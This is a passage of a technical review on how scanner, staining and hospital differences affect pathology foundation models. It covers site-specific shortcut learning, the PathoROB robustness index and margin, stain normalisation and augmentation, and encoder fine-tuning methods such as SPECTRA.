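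The models' final answers also changed from scanner to scanner. The team measured agreement between the five scanners with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if each slide gets the same answer on every scanner and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the encoder and the task, so even the best combination gave some patients different answers on different scanners.

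Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) had already found that the output of foundation models varies with the scanner, in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*. They used lung cancer samples and a different task, predicting whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, so the problem isn't limited to breast cancer.

The way a scanner changes the feature vectors may explain why the order survives. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted the vectors that one encoder gave to the same stained tissue on different scanners. The clouds of points had similar shapes but lay in different places, as if each scanner had added a fixed offset. If an offset $d$ is added to every patch and the attention weights stay the same, the slide's pooled vector becomes

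$$z' = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,(h_i + d) = z + d$$

because the weights sum to 1. A classifier that takes a weighted sum of the entries in $z$ would then raise or lower every slide's score by the same amount. The order would be unchanged, and the slides closest to the cut-off would get a different answer. In practice the attention weights would change a little as well, and a plot in a few dimensions can hide more complicated shifts, so this is only an approximation.

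Schoenpflug and colleagues measured only AUC, so the scores themselves could have shifted more than the small changes in AUC suggest. They leave score stability to future work. Their results are good evidence that most models still rank patients in roughly the right order under different stains, but not that a fixed cut-off remains safe.

A pathologist would find this fault hard to notice because the image looks normal, the tissue belongs to the patient, and the heat map may look much as it did before. The warning sign would be a change in the proportion of slides the model flags, which someone has to track over many patients.

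### Tasks that depend on fine detail

Scanner changes do more harm in some tasks than in others. Pathologists count dividing cells to judge how aggressive a tumour is, and a model has to recognise these cells from small details in the nucleus. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, found that detectors trained on images from one scanner averaged an F1 of 0.683 on images from that scanner and 0.325 on images from a different one. Current models would probably do better, because those detectors were conventional networks and training on one scanner is close to a worst case.

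Tumour outlining transfers much more easily. Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, tested one model on bowel cancer slides from five scanners. They compared the model's outline with a pathologist's using the Dice score (F1 applied to area), which ranged only from 82.9% to 84.6%. The model produces its outline by applying a cut-off to its own scores, so a large shift in those scores between scanners should have made the Dice score vary more.

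Training on 20,270 images from four kinds of cancer, made on two scanners, probably helped. A tumour is also a large object, so an error of a few cells at its edge barely affects the Dice score. The result shows that a model can perform consistently across scanners, but it would be a mistake to expect the same of a model that predicts a mutation or a protein marker, because the visible signs of these are much subtler.

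### Why the rankings of encoders disagree

The studies disagree about which encoder is steadiest, which makes it hard for a hospital or developer to solve the problem by choosing that encoder. The encoder that Chai and colleagues call UNI-v2 appears to be the one that is called UNI2-h in the other studies.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues, slides from 74 institutions | Virchow lost 6 points, UNI-v2 lost 10, CONCH-v1.5 lost 17 |
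| Chai and colleagues, training on another scanner | UNI-v2 stayed accurate, Virchow and CONCH-v1.5 did not |
| Schoenpflug and colleagues, simulated stains | UNI2-h steadier than Virchow2 |
| Thiringer and colleagues, five scanners | The two CONCH versions gave the most consistent answers in four of five tasks |

Chai and colleagues' two tests ranked UNI-v2 and Virchow in opposite orders. In the first test, the slides came from 74 institutions and differed in staining, preparation and patients, while in the second only the scanner changed. An encoder can be robust to some of these differences but not others.

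The comparison between Chai and colleagues and Schoenpflug and colleagues is even less direct. Virchow and Virchow2 are different models trained on different data. One study measured accuracy on real slides, while the other measured the range of the AUC under simulated colours. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. Chai and colleagues' test set had an average of 58 slides per tumour type, so a difference of 3.5 points between two models' losses is not large. Schoenpflug and colleagues trained 100 models per encoder and found wide differences among them, so a study that trains only one or a few classifiers per encoder could easily get an unusually steady or unsteady one.

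How robust a model appears depends on the measure. CONCH-v1.5 was among the most consistent encoders in the Stockholm study, perhaps because its developers trained it on a very varied collection of captioned images, yet it lost 17 points on Chai and colleagues' outside slides. Both results can be right because a model can give the same answer on all five scanners and be wrong every time. The CONCH models were also not among the most accurate in the Stockholm study.

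Tests that use only feature vectors also rank encoders differently. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark that measures whether an encoder groups patches by tissue or by the hospital they came from. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that Virchow2 does better on PathoROB than UNI2-h, scoring 0.861 against 0.757. But the same paper also tested how often an encoder could pick out the matching spot among 256 candidates after a change of stain. UNI2-h was right 76% of the time and Virchow2 70%. UNI2-h also did better when only the scanner changed, with 94% against 85%.

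Thiringer and colleagues found that newer and larger encoders were not consistently steadier than older ones either. CTransPath, a fairly small encoder from 2022, gave more consistent answers than several of its much larger successors. One of the ten best models in the simulated-stain study also uses CTransPath, although Schoenpflug and colleagues note that earlier work had rated it as less robust. They suggest that the pooling network's training made up for the encoder's weakness. That network was trained on data from more than 13,000 patients in 16 groups, while the team's own 300 models had data from 591 patients.

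A ranking of encoders is therefore weak evidence about any particular product. A hospital would learn more by scanning a few dozen of its own slides on each of its scanners, running the finished model on all the images, and counting how many patients' results change from one scanner to another.

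## Do models learn the hospital instead of the disease?

Differences between hospitals' slides can also mislead a model during training. If most slides of one disease come from one hospital, the look of that hospital's slides becomes a clue to the diagnosis, and the model may learn the clue instead of the disease. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Models built on foundation models do it too, but the harm depends largely on which slides the developers used for training.

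### How a shortcut passes an ordinary test

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each supply 100 slides for a model that distinguishes subtype A of a cancer from subtype B. North stains its slides dark, and South stains them pale.

| | Subtype A | Subtype B |
|---|---|---|
| North (dark) | 90 | 10 |
| South (pale) | 10 | 90 |

A model could ignore the cells, answer A for every dark slide and B for every pale one, and be right on 180 of the 200 slides, or 90%. Developers normally test a model on slides they kept out of training, but if they pick those slides at random, the test set has the same mix and the model again scores about 90%.

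At a third hospital, which stains dark and sees both subtypes equally often, the model calls every slide A and gets half of them wrong. It had already made the same mistake at North, where it got every subtype B slide wrong, but there were only ten. The developers could have found this error by calculating accuracy for each subtype within each hospital, or by testing the model on a hospital that supplied no training slides.

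A real model would probably use both colour and cells. Colour is an easy clue to learn because every patch has it, while the cells that distinguish the subtypes may appear in only a few.

### Site signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Many pathology models learned from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which holds over 20,000 slides from more than 140 institutions. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a conventional network to identify which site had submitted a slide. Across six cancers, its AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. The team called the features that identify a site its "site-specific signature".

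Hospitals also treat different patients, so part of a signature could reflect real biological differences, though that part seems small. A network given only clinical facts, such as age and tumour stage, had an average AUC of 0.623 for the same task.

Stain normalisation, which recolours slides to match a reference, did not remove the signatures. The AUC for identifying the site stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method the team tried. Recolouring evened out some differences in average colour but had little effect on texture, the way brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. Software could try to even out texture too, but texture also carries information about the tumour.

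The team then checked whether models use these signatures. They trained models to predict 58 features of patients and their tumours, and tested each in two ways. In the ordinary test, they divided the patients into three groups, trained on two, tested on the third, and rotated the groups. Slides from one site could be in all three groups. In the stricter test, they kept each site within a single group, so no model was tested on slides from a site it had trained on. An optimisation program chose which sites to put together so that the feature being predicted was about equally common in each group.

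Keeping the sites apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that models could predict in the ordinary test, 51 had a lower AUC in the stricter test, and predictions for 20 were no longer reliably better than guessing.

| Feature | AUC with sites mixed | AUC with sites kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RNF43 mutation, bowel cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
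| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| No progression within three years, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Some of the genetic changes are rare, so chance probably explains part of these drops, especially where the AUC ended up well below 0.5. A model may also do worse at a new site because the slides look unfamiliar, without having learned a shortcut. If a real biological pattern occurs at only one site, keeping that site apart will hide it.

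Predictions of tumour grade and the main breast cancer subtypes, which pathologists can see for themselves on an HE slide, hardly got worse. The big losses were mostly in predictions of ancestry, survival and genetic changes, which a pathologist can't check by eye. A pathologist reviewing one of these predictions would therefore have little chance of noticing that it was based on the hospital's stain.

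The most direct evidence of a shortcut comes from models' predictions of ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. When its slides were in the training data, models more often assigned African ancestry to tissue from its patients of European ancestry. A shortcut would produce this error, but the test was small, with only three patients of European ancestry among the 20 checked.

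This could make a model unfair even if it isn't trained to predict ancestry. Women of African ancestry with breast cancer have a poorer prognosis on average, and delayed or inadequate treatment may be part of the reason. A survival model could learn to associate the staining used at hospitals that treat many of these women with worse outcomes. An effect of unequal care would then look like a property of the tumour.

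Howard and colleagues recommend that researchers report how the outcome varies between sites and, if it does vary, never train and test a model on the same site. They add that a model can pass a test at outside hospitals and still have biases it learned from staining.

### Foundation models recognise the hospital too

Howard's networks learned directly from TCGA slides. A foundation model is usually trained on far more slides, so it might have learned to ignore the differences between laboratories. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches, covering five cancers from five centres. They had to choose the centres carefully because, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out, each TCGA site code stands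 for one institution and one type of cancer, so identifying the code also identifies the cancer.

A simple classifier could identify the centre from the feature vectors with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the type of cancer with only about 69% to 83% accuracy.

The team also looked at how errors arose in a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same centre as the patch. For one model, Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours.

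The PathoROB benchmark, by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, extended this work to 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres. It contains about 100,000 image patches from 28 classes of tissue or disease. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, the hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy, and all 20 models had robustness deficits.

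### The robustness index

PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, compares how strongly disease and hospital determine which patches a model treats as similar. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take one patch, such as a tumour patch from North.
2. Find the patches with the most similar feature vectors, leaving out any from the same slide. These are its neighbours.
3. Note whether each neighbour has the same disease label and whether it comes from the same centre.
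4. Discard neighbours that match on both or on neither, because they don't show which of the two matters more.
5. Repeat for every patch and add up the counts.

The index is then

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here $SO$ counts neighbours with the same disease from another centre, and $OS$ counts neighbours with another disease from the same centre. The index is 1 when all the counted neighbours share the disease but not the centre, and 0 when they all share the centre but not the disease.

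Suppose the tumour patch has 11 neighbours. Six are tumour from North, three are tumour from South, one is normal tissue from North and one is normal tissue from South. Only four of them count, and three of those are tumour, so this patch alone would give an index of 0.75.

De Jong and colleagues used an earlier version, which divides the number of neighbours with the same disease by the number from the same centre. In this example it would be 9/7, or 1.29. The six neighbours that match on disease and centre count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the result towards 1. The ten models ranged from 0.74 to 1.2, and only Virchow2 was above 1. PathoROB uses a newer, different scale. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 on that scale. Fine-tuning has since brought several encoders to around 0.9.

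The index can't show exactly what makes the hospital recognisable. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* notes that "centre" covers surgical technique and laboratory protocols as well as staining and scanners.

### The robustness margin

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that the index leaves out many patches because none of the neighbours it considers are informative. On PathoROB's lymph node patches, they used the 11 nearest neighbours, but the first informative neighbour was typically around the 149th. Only 10% to 46% of the patches contributed to the index, depending on the model, so two models' scores could describe quite different sets of patches.

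Their alternative keeps searching until it has found the five nearest patches of each informative kind. It then compares the average distances:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

Here $d_{SO}$ is a patch's average distance to the five nearest patches with the same disease from another centre, and $d_{OS}$ is its average distance to the five nearest with another disease from the same centre. If these are 0.20 and 0.30, the margin is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. A negative margin means that the nearest patches with another disease from the same centre are closer, on average, than the nearest with the same disease from another centre.

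Every patch gets its own margin, so a developer can see how many patches the hospital dominates and how badly. The index gives only a single total. These are some of the results for the lymph node patches:

| Encoder | Index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 0.20 | 23% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.664 | 0.08 | 22% |
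| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.375 | 0.01 | 47% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93% |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but the hospital dominates in nearly twice as many patches with CONCH. CONCH and H-optimus-1 have almost the same index, although their margins on typical patches differ clearly. GenBio-PathFM had the smallest share of patches with a margin of zero or below among the 20 encoders, but that share was still 9%.

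The margin adds little to the index for choosing between encoders, because the two rank them almost identically (a correlation of 0.95). It should be more useful for finding out which patches are vulnerable, for example whether they come mostly from one rare type of tissue, but Grisi and colleagues have yet to demonstrate that use. Both measures require someone to name the suspected cause in advance, so neither would reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

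### When a recognisable hospital leads to wrong answers

A model can still get the diagnosis right when its features reveal the hospital. On the same lymph node patches, simple classifiers identified the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy and distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy. The features contain both kinds of information, and the training slides determine which one a classifier relies on.

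In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) showed that classifiers can learn the hospital instead of the disease. They used nine foundation models and lymph node patches from two Dutch hospitals, and changed only the training mix. In the test set, all the normal tissue came from the first hospital and all the cancer from the second. When each hospital supplied equal amounts of cancer and normal tissue for training, accuracy was over 90%. When cancer made up 83% of the first hospital's training patches and 17% of the second's, accuracy fell markedly. When the first supplied only cancer and the second only normal tissue, the classifiers did worse than guessing.

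That test set was a worst case because it exactly reversed the training pattern. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a fairer test on whole slides, with no link between hospital and diagnosis in the test set. They trained models on data with five different strengths of that link, measured by Cramér's V, which is 0 for no link, 1 for a complete link and 0.8 in the example with North and South. They tested six foundation models on four datasets, with attention pooling and with TransMIL.

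Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, but the size of the drop varied widely. The team averaged each model's balanced accuracy over the five strengths, giving the two extremes half weight. For skin tumours, every combination averaged between 82% and 89%. For two subtypes of lung cancer, the models built on CONCH and KEEP, which were also trained on text, averaged 81% to 84%, while those built on the other four encoders averaged 62% to 69%. These averages also depend on how hard each task was to begin with, so they don't measure the effect of the shortcut alone. Overall, attention pooling scored 1.2 percentage points higher than TransMIL.

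The robustness margin predicts fairly well which encoders will lose the most accuracy. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers under the same kind of growing link and found that encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals that had supplied training slides and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones.

So the inference holds when the diagnosis is correlated with the hospital in the training data and that correlation later changes. It is weaker when the disease is easy to see. If the correlation stays the same, as it might when a hospital uses a model trained on its own slides, overall accuracy can remain high, but patients who don't fit the pattern, like those with subtype B at North, will still get wrong answers.

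Ebbert and Della Corte give a counterexample from prostate cancer grading. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, made it easiest to identify which slide a patch came from (90.3%), yet it also graded patches from new slides best (59.7%). Virchow2 scored lower on both slide identification (81.0%) and grading (47.2%). An encoder that captures more detail may capture more of both the disease and the slide. But the benchmark has only nine slides, all from one hospital, so it tests recognition of slides rather than hospitals.

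Training on slides from a single hospital prevents this shortcut, because the hospital is then the same for every diagnosis, but it does not make a model safe to use elsewhere. *Deep Learning From Routine Histology Improves Risk Stratification for Biochemical Recurrence* (2026) compared encoders for predicting whether prostate cancer would return, using training slides from one hospital. With Prost40M, a small encoder specialised in prostate tissue, the score fell from 0.646 on that hospital's own test slides to 0.573 on an outside collection. Virchow2 scored between 0.663 and 0.701 on three outside collections. Prost40M also has a much lower median margin than Virchow2 on the lymph node patches (−0.32 versus 0.20). Its small size and narrow training could explain both results.

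Researchers disagree about whether an encoder should contain any information about the hospital. One could argue that an encoder is supposed to capture real differences, including those between hospitals, and that the next network can learn to ignore them. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's influence cleanly afterwards, because hospitals treat different patients, so information about the hospital overlaps with information about its patients.

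Attempts to remove the hospital signal have had mixed results. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) trained a small add-on network to hide which hospital each slide came from. Disease classification stayed as good or improved, particularly on slides unlike the training data. Carretero and colleagues used ComBat, a statistical method that removes each centre's typical offset and spread from the features. It lowered the average accuracy in 34 of 48 combinations. This may be partly because hospital and disease overlap. North's slides are dark on average, but they also mostly show subtype A, so subtracting their average can remove some of the disease signal along with the stain.

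## Can staining differences be corrected or trained away?

Developers can recolour slides to a common standard, or train a model on varied colours so that it learns to ignore the differences. Both approaches helped older networks a great deal. They help less with models built on a fixed foundation model, and recolouring may even lower the accuracy of those models. Adding training slides from other laboratories or retraining part of the encoder works better for them.

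### The Macenko method

One of the most widely used methods of recolouring, or stain normalisation, dates from 2009 and comes from Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues, in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*. It estimates the two stain vectors from the slide's own colours:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density (OD).
2. Drop the nearly white pixels, which have an OD below 0.15. The method uses base-10 logarithms, so these pixels let through more than about 71% of the light.
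3. Treat the red, green and blue ODs of each remaining pixel as a point in space. Mixtures of two dyes all lie on one plane, so find the plane that fits the points best, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
4. Project the points onto that plane and measure the direction of each one from the origin as an angle.
5. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles. These two directions are the stain vectors.
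6. Use the vectors to calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains.
7. For each dye, find the 99th percentile of its amount among pixels that contain mostly that dye. Rescale the amounts so that this value matches the reference.
8. Multiply the new amounts by the reference's stain vectors, add the two results, and convert the sum back to brightness.

Step 5 uses the extremes because a pixel cannot contain a negative amount of dye, so every mixture must lie between the two pure dyes. Taking percentiles instead of the outermost points stops a few odd pixels from determining the result.

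The purple pixel from the earlier example has one unit of haematoxylin, half a unit of eosin, and brightness values of 120, 81 and 146. If the slide has a third more haematoxylin than the reference and a sixth less eosin, step 7 changes the amounts to 0.75 units of haematoxylin and 0.6 of eosin. If the reference's stain vectors are (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for haematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin, the rebuilt pixel has brightness values of about 150, 83 and 192, a lighter and bluer purple.

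The method assumes that the slide contains exactly two dyes and plenty of each. Macenko and colleagues report that results are sometimes inconsistent with three or more stains. Ink or brown skin pigment could plausibly cause similar trouble. An area with almost no nuclei is also likely to cause problems, because both colour extremes would be shades of eosin and the software would treat one as haematoxylin.

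Step 7 can also remove signs of disease. It adjusts each slide so that the 99th percentile of haematoxylin intensity matches the reference, whether the dark colour comes from the staining or the tissue. Cancer cells often have unusually dark nuclei, and if those nuclei set the 99th percentile, the software lightens them.

The original test used only five melanomas and seven harmless moles. Correction made it easier to tell the two groups apart by measurements of their nuclei, but the paper shows this only in a graph.

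### Other ways to recolour, and how they can alter tissue

The Vahadane method, another common choice, estimates the stain vectors and the amounts of dye together. It assumes that no amount is negative and that most spots contain mainly one dye. It keeps its map of each dye and replaces only the colours, to try to preserve the tissue's structure. The one-dye assumption is weakest where a nucleus overlaps pink material, so the software may assign too much of the colour there to one dye.

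The method also has to search for its answer step by step, which can lead to a poor one. Macenko and colleagues noted this problem in earlier methods of the same family, one of which could produce two purple stain vectors. The assumption about single dyes should make that less likely.

Generative methods use a network to redraw the image. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces images in the reference style while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning*, a 2025 review, explains that the two improve by competing. To preserve the tissue's structure, *StainGAN* (2018) added a round trip in which the software converts an image to another laboratory's colours and back, and training penalises any difference from the original.

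The round trip doesn't guarantee that tissue structure is preserved, because a network could change a nucleus on the way out and restore it on the way back without any penalty. In *Self-Supervised Semantic Guidance For Structure Preserving Stain Normalization*, Mahapatra, Bozorgtabar and colleagues (2020) point out that GAN methods don't explicitly use information about tissue structure, and they added a second network to supply it.

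The worst outcome would be an image that looks normal but is wrong. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* describes this danger in a related technology that generates an HE image from unstained tissue. Pathologists can easily spot a generated tear or fold, but realistic invented tissue is hard to tell from the rest. The risk is probably smaller with normalisation, which starts from a stained image and so needs to generate much less.

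*SemaNorm* (Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recolouring affects the detection of nuclei by running detection software on bowel tissue images before and after normalisation. With the Macenko method, 88% of the nuclei matched, and their centres shifted by a median of 2.4 pixels. Reinhard's older method, which matches the average and spread of the colours, did worse, with 84% matched and a median shift of 5.1 pixels.

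Both methods recolour each pixel in place, so neither can move a nucleus. The detection software must therefore be causing the shifts by drawing different outlines on the recoloured images. The shifts still matter, because a diagnostic model may be just as sensitive to the recolouring.

With SemaNorm, the team's own method, 94% of the nuclei still matched after normalisation. Its training penalises changes to nuclei and to a foundation model's feature vectors. The team then trained a small conventional network to detect cancer in lymph nodes and tested it on images from a hospital it had not seen. Accuracy was 78.1% without normalisation, 85.7% with Macenko and 91.6% with SemaNorm. The team deliberately chose a stain-sensitive network, so these gains show what normalisation can do for older designs. They didn't compare SemaNorm with any GAN method.

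### Stain augmentation

With augmentation, developers randomly vary the colours of the training images instead of making all slides look alike. The diagnoses stay the same, so the model can no longer rely on one laboratory's shade of purple.

The classic comparison is *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* by Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), who trained 760 conventional networks on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on slides with different staining, mostly from other laboratories. The data came from nine centres and covered four tasks, including finding dividing cells and spotting cancer in lymph nodes.

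Their best augmentation method separated the two dyes, made a small random change to each, and rebuilt the image. The table gives the AUC on three of the nine outside test sets.

| Training method | Lymph nodes, Utrecht | Prostate, outside centre | Bowel, Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.406 | 0.624 | 0.701 |
| Macenko normalisation only | 0.902 | 0.791 | 0.836 |
| Augmentation only | 0.968 | 0.879 | 0.895 |
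| Both | 0.948 | 0.834 | 0.927 |

Without augmentation or normalisation, some networks did worse than guessing in Utrecht, and results there varied widely between repeat runs. Augmentation alone ranked first across all nine test sets. Adding Macenko normalisation raised the AUC in Heidelberg but lowered it on the other two sets shown here. Even converting the slides to greyscale, with random changes in brightness and contrast, ranked above every combination that used Macenko.

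The augmented training also included blur, noise and stretching, but these were not the main reason for the improvement. When training varied these along with brightness and contrast, but not colour, the AUC in Utrecht was only 0.177. Augmentation reduced performance on the home hospital's slides by less than 1%. It also adds no work when the model is in use, whereas Macenko normalisation took nearly two hours for one large slide on the team's system.

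Tellez and colleagues recommended that developers always use colour augmentation and treat normalisation as optional. That was good advice for networks that learn directly from images, but most pathology models no longer do.

### Why a fixed foundation model changes the answer

Developers who use a frozen encoder usually compute each slide's feature vectors once and store them. To augment the colours, they would have to recolour every patch and run it through the encoder again, so ten versions of each slide would take ten times the computing. This would not change the encoder, because only the pooling network and classifier are still being trained. The encoder's pre-training has usually included many colours already, both in the original slides and in altered copies of them.

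Normalisation also has less left to correct. It can even do harm, because recolouring can introduce odd colours or lose detail, and a frozen encoder, unlike a network trained from scratch on normalised images, cannot adapt to those changes.

Recolouring changes what these encoders produce. Chattoraj and colleagues compared UNI's feature vectors before and after Macenko normalisation and found a similarity of 0.952, where 1 means no change. They suggest that normalisation may have altered the image's content as well as its colour, but the figure alone doesn't show this, because successful normalisation should also change the vectors if they contain information about the stain.

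*Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) better separates normalisation's effects on slide and disease information. After Macenko normalisation, every model's vectors depended less on which slide a patch came from. They also depended less on the disease, though this drop was smaller, so normalisation removed some useful information along with the unwanted slide information.

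Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the task. Schwarzmann, Stöhr and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, trained models to predict four molecular subtypes of cancer of the womb lining, using public slides from 657 patients. They tested the models on 289 patients from routine work at a German hospital. Without normalisation, the mean AUC was 0.753 with the encoder CTransPath and 0.761 with UNI. With Macenko normalisation, these values fell to 0.701 and 0.688, respectively.

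The true loss may be smaller, because the paper is inconsistent. According to a later sentence in its results, CTransPath did better with normalisation. The discussion also gives 0.701 as CTransPath's average *without* normalisation over the four cancer subtypes alone. This average excludes a fifth class, non-tumour tissue, which was easy to recognise. If the normalised averages also exclude that class, normalisation made no difference to CTransPath and lowered UNI's average by about 0.03. Either way, these averages don't support using normalisation. The hospital scanned its slides on two scanners, and the results barely differed between them, so there was little scanner variation to correct.

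By contrast, *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) reports that foundation models averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy on a normalised collection of bowel cancer patches and 86.9% on an unnormalised one. These are different datasets, so something other than colour could explain part of the gap. *NucFuseRank* (2026) found that normalisation improved the outlining of nuclei with three training datasets, worsened it with four and made little difference with another three.

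Because the results are so mixed, developers shouldn't normalise by default. They can test the finished model on local slides with and without normalisation and keep whichever version works better.

### Adding slides from other laboratories

Real slides from other laboratories differ in more ways than software can imitate. In their soft-tissue tumour study, Chai and colleagues added 121 outside slides, about nine for each tumour type, to the 835 from the specialist hospital and retrained the classifiers.

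| Model | Earlier fall on outside slides (points) | Significant improvement with 121 slides? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 35.5 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Google Path Foundation | 17.5 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 17.4 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| UNI-v2 | 9.7 | Yes (p < 0.002) |
| PRISM | 7.1 | No (p = 0.329) |
| TITAN | 6.3 | No (p = 0.238) |
| Virchow | 6.2 | No (p = 0.478) |

The four models that had lost the most improved significantly, but the three that had lost the least did not. The paper reports a substantial improvement for all the patch-based foundation models, but its own significance test doesn't support that for Virchow. The test also treated two sets of answers on the same 813 slides as if they came from different slides, so it could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

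The added slides also improved results for nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma, the two tumour types on which models had performed worst. Google Path Foundation, UNI-v2 and CONCH-v1.5 became slightly less accurate on the specialist hospital's own slides, but this is a minor drawback for a model meant for many hospitals.

The 121 slides came from the same multi-hospital collection as the test slides, and the paper doesn't describe separating training and test slides by hospital. The improvement may therefore be smaller at a hospital that supplied no training slides. Developers also need to spread the added slides across diagnoses. If most of them showed one tumour type, the outside hospitals' staining would become a new shortcut for identifying that tumour.

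One of the study's authors works at Google Health, and Google makes Path Foundation. That model was among the weaker ones on outside slides, so there is no sign that the connection favoured it.

### Retraining the encoder

In 2026, two teams changed the encoder itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, which uses the 91 matched images in PLISM. Software had aligned these images, so each of 16,278 tissue locations has a patch for every combination of stain and scanner.

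The original encoder stays frozen, and training adjusts only small add-on matrices with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the encoder. In each step, the software picks two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 places in the tissue. For each patch from the first combination, the encoder has to identify the patch from the same place among the 900 from the second. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the encoder has to match patches by their tissue rather than their colour.

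In simplified form, the loss that training reduces is

$$\text{loss}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the first patch of place $i$ and the second patch of place $j$, and $\tau$ is 0.07. The fraction acts as the probability of choosing the right match. With only three candidates, similarities of 0.80 for the true match and 0.75 and 0.60 for the others give a probability of 0.65. Training pushes this probability towards 1 by bringing matching patches together and moving the others apart.

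The team applied SPECTRA to seven encoders and kept two scanners and three stains out of training. Before SPECTRA, the encoders found the right match among 256 candidates 75% to 98% of the time with a new scanner. Afterwards, all were above 99%. With a new stain, the range rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The tissue was the same as in training, so these results test new colours only. On 38 slide-level tasks from a separate public collection, the average AUC rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

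The second recipe comes from the company Waiv. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that the recipe raised the mean robustness index across ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. The index measures whether the feature vectors reflect disease more strongly than hospital. Five of the ten models also appear in the SPECTRA study.

| Encoder | Index before | After SPECTRA | After Waiv's recipe |
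|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Waiv has released two of its retrained encoders but has not described its training method, so outsiders can test those models but cannot reproduce the work. SPECTRA, whose code is public, achieved similar results, which makes Waiv's figures more credible. SPECTRA's own scores on the index are somewhat inflated because the team used the index to decide when to stop training.

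Waiv's abstract also reports a 43% increase in performance. That figure matches the average improvement in the models' combined *ranks* on three sets of tests. The underlying scores rose much less, with the average on 63 slide-level tasks, for example, going from 54.9 to 56.6. This is still a useful gain, since one might expect an encoder to lose some information about disease when it learns to ignore stains and scanners.

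The encoders may still have lost some information. With SPECTRA, results on one dataset from The Cancer Genome Atlas fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The encoders may have stopped using hospital signatures, which are closely tied to cancer type in that archive, or they may have lost real signs of disease. The experiments can't show which explanation is right.

SPECTRA also worsened calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, for four of the seven encoders. Waiv's recipe improved calibration for five encoders and worsened it for five. A hospital that switches to a retrained encoder would need to retrain the classifier and set its cut-off again, even if the new model ranks patients better.

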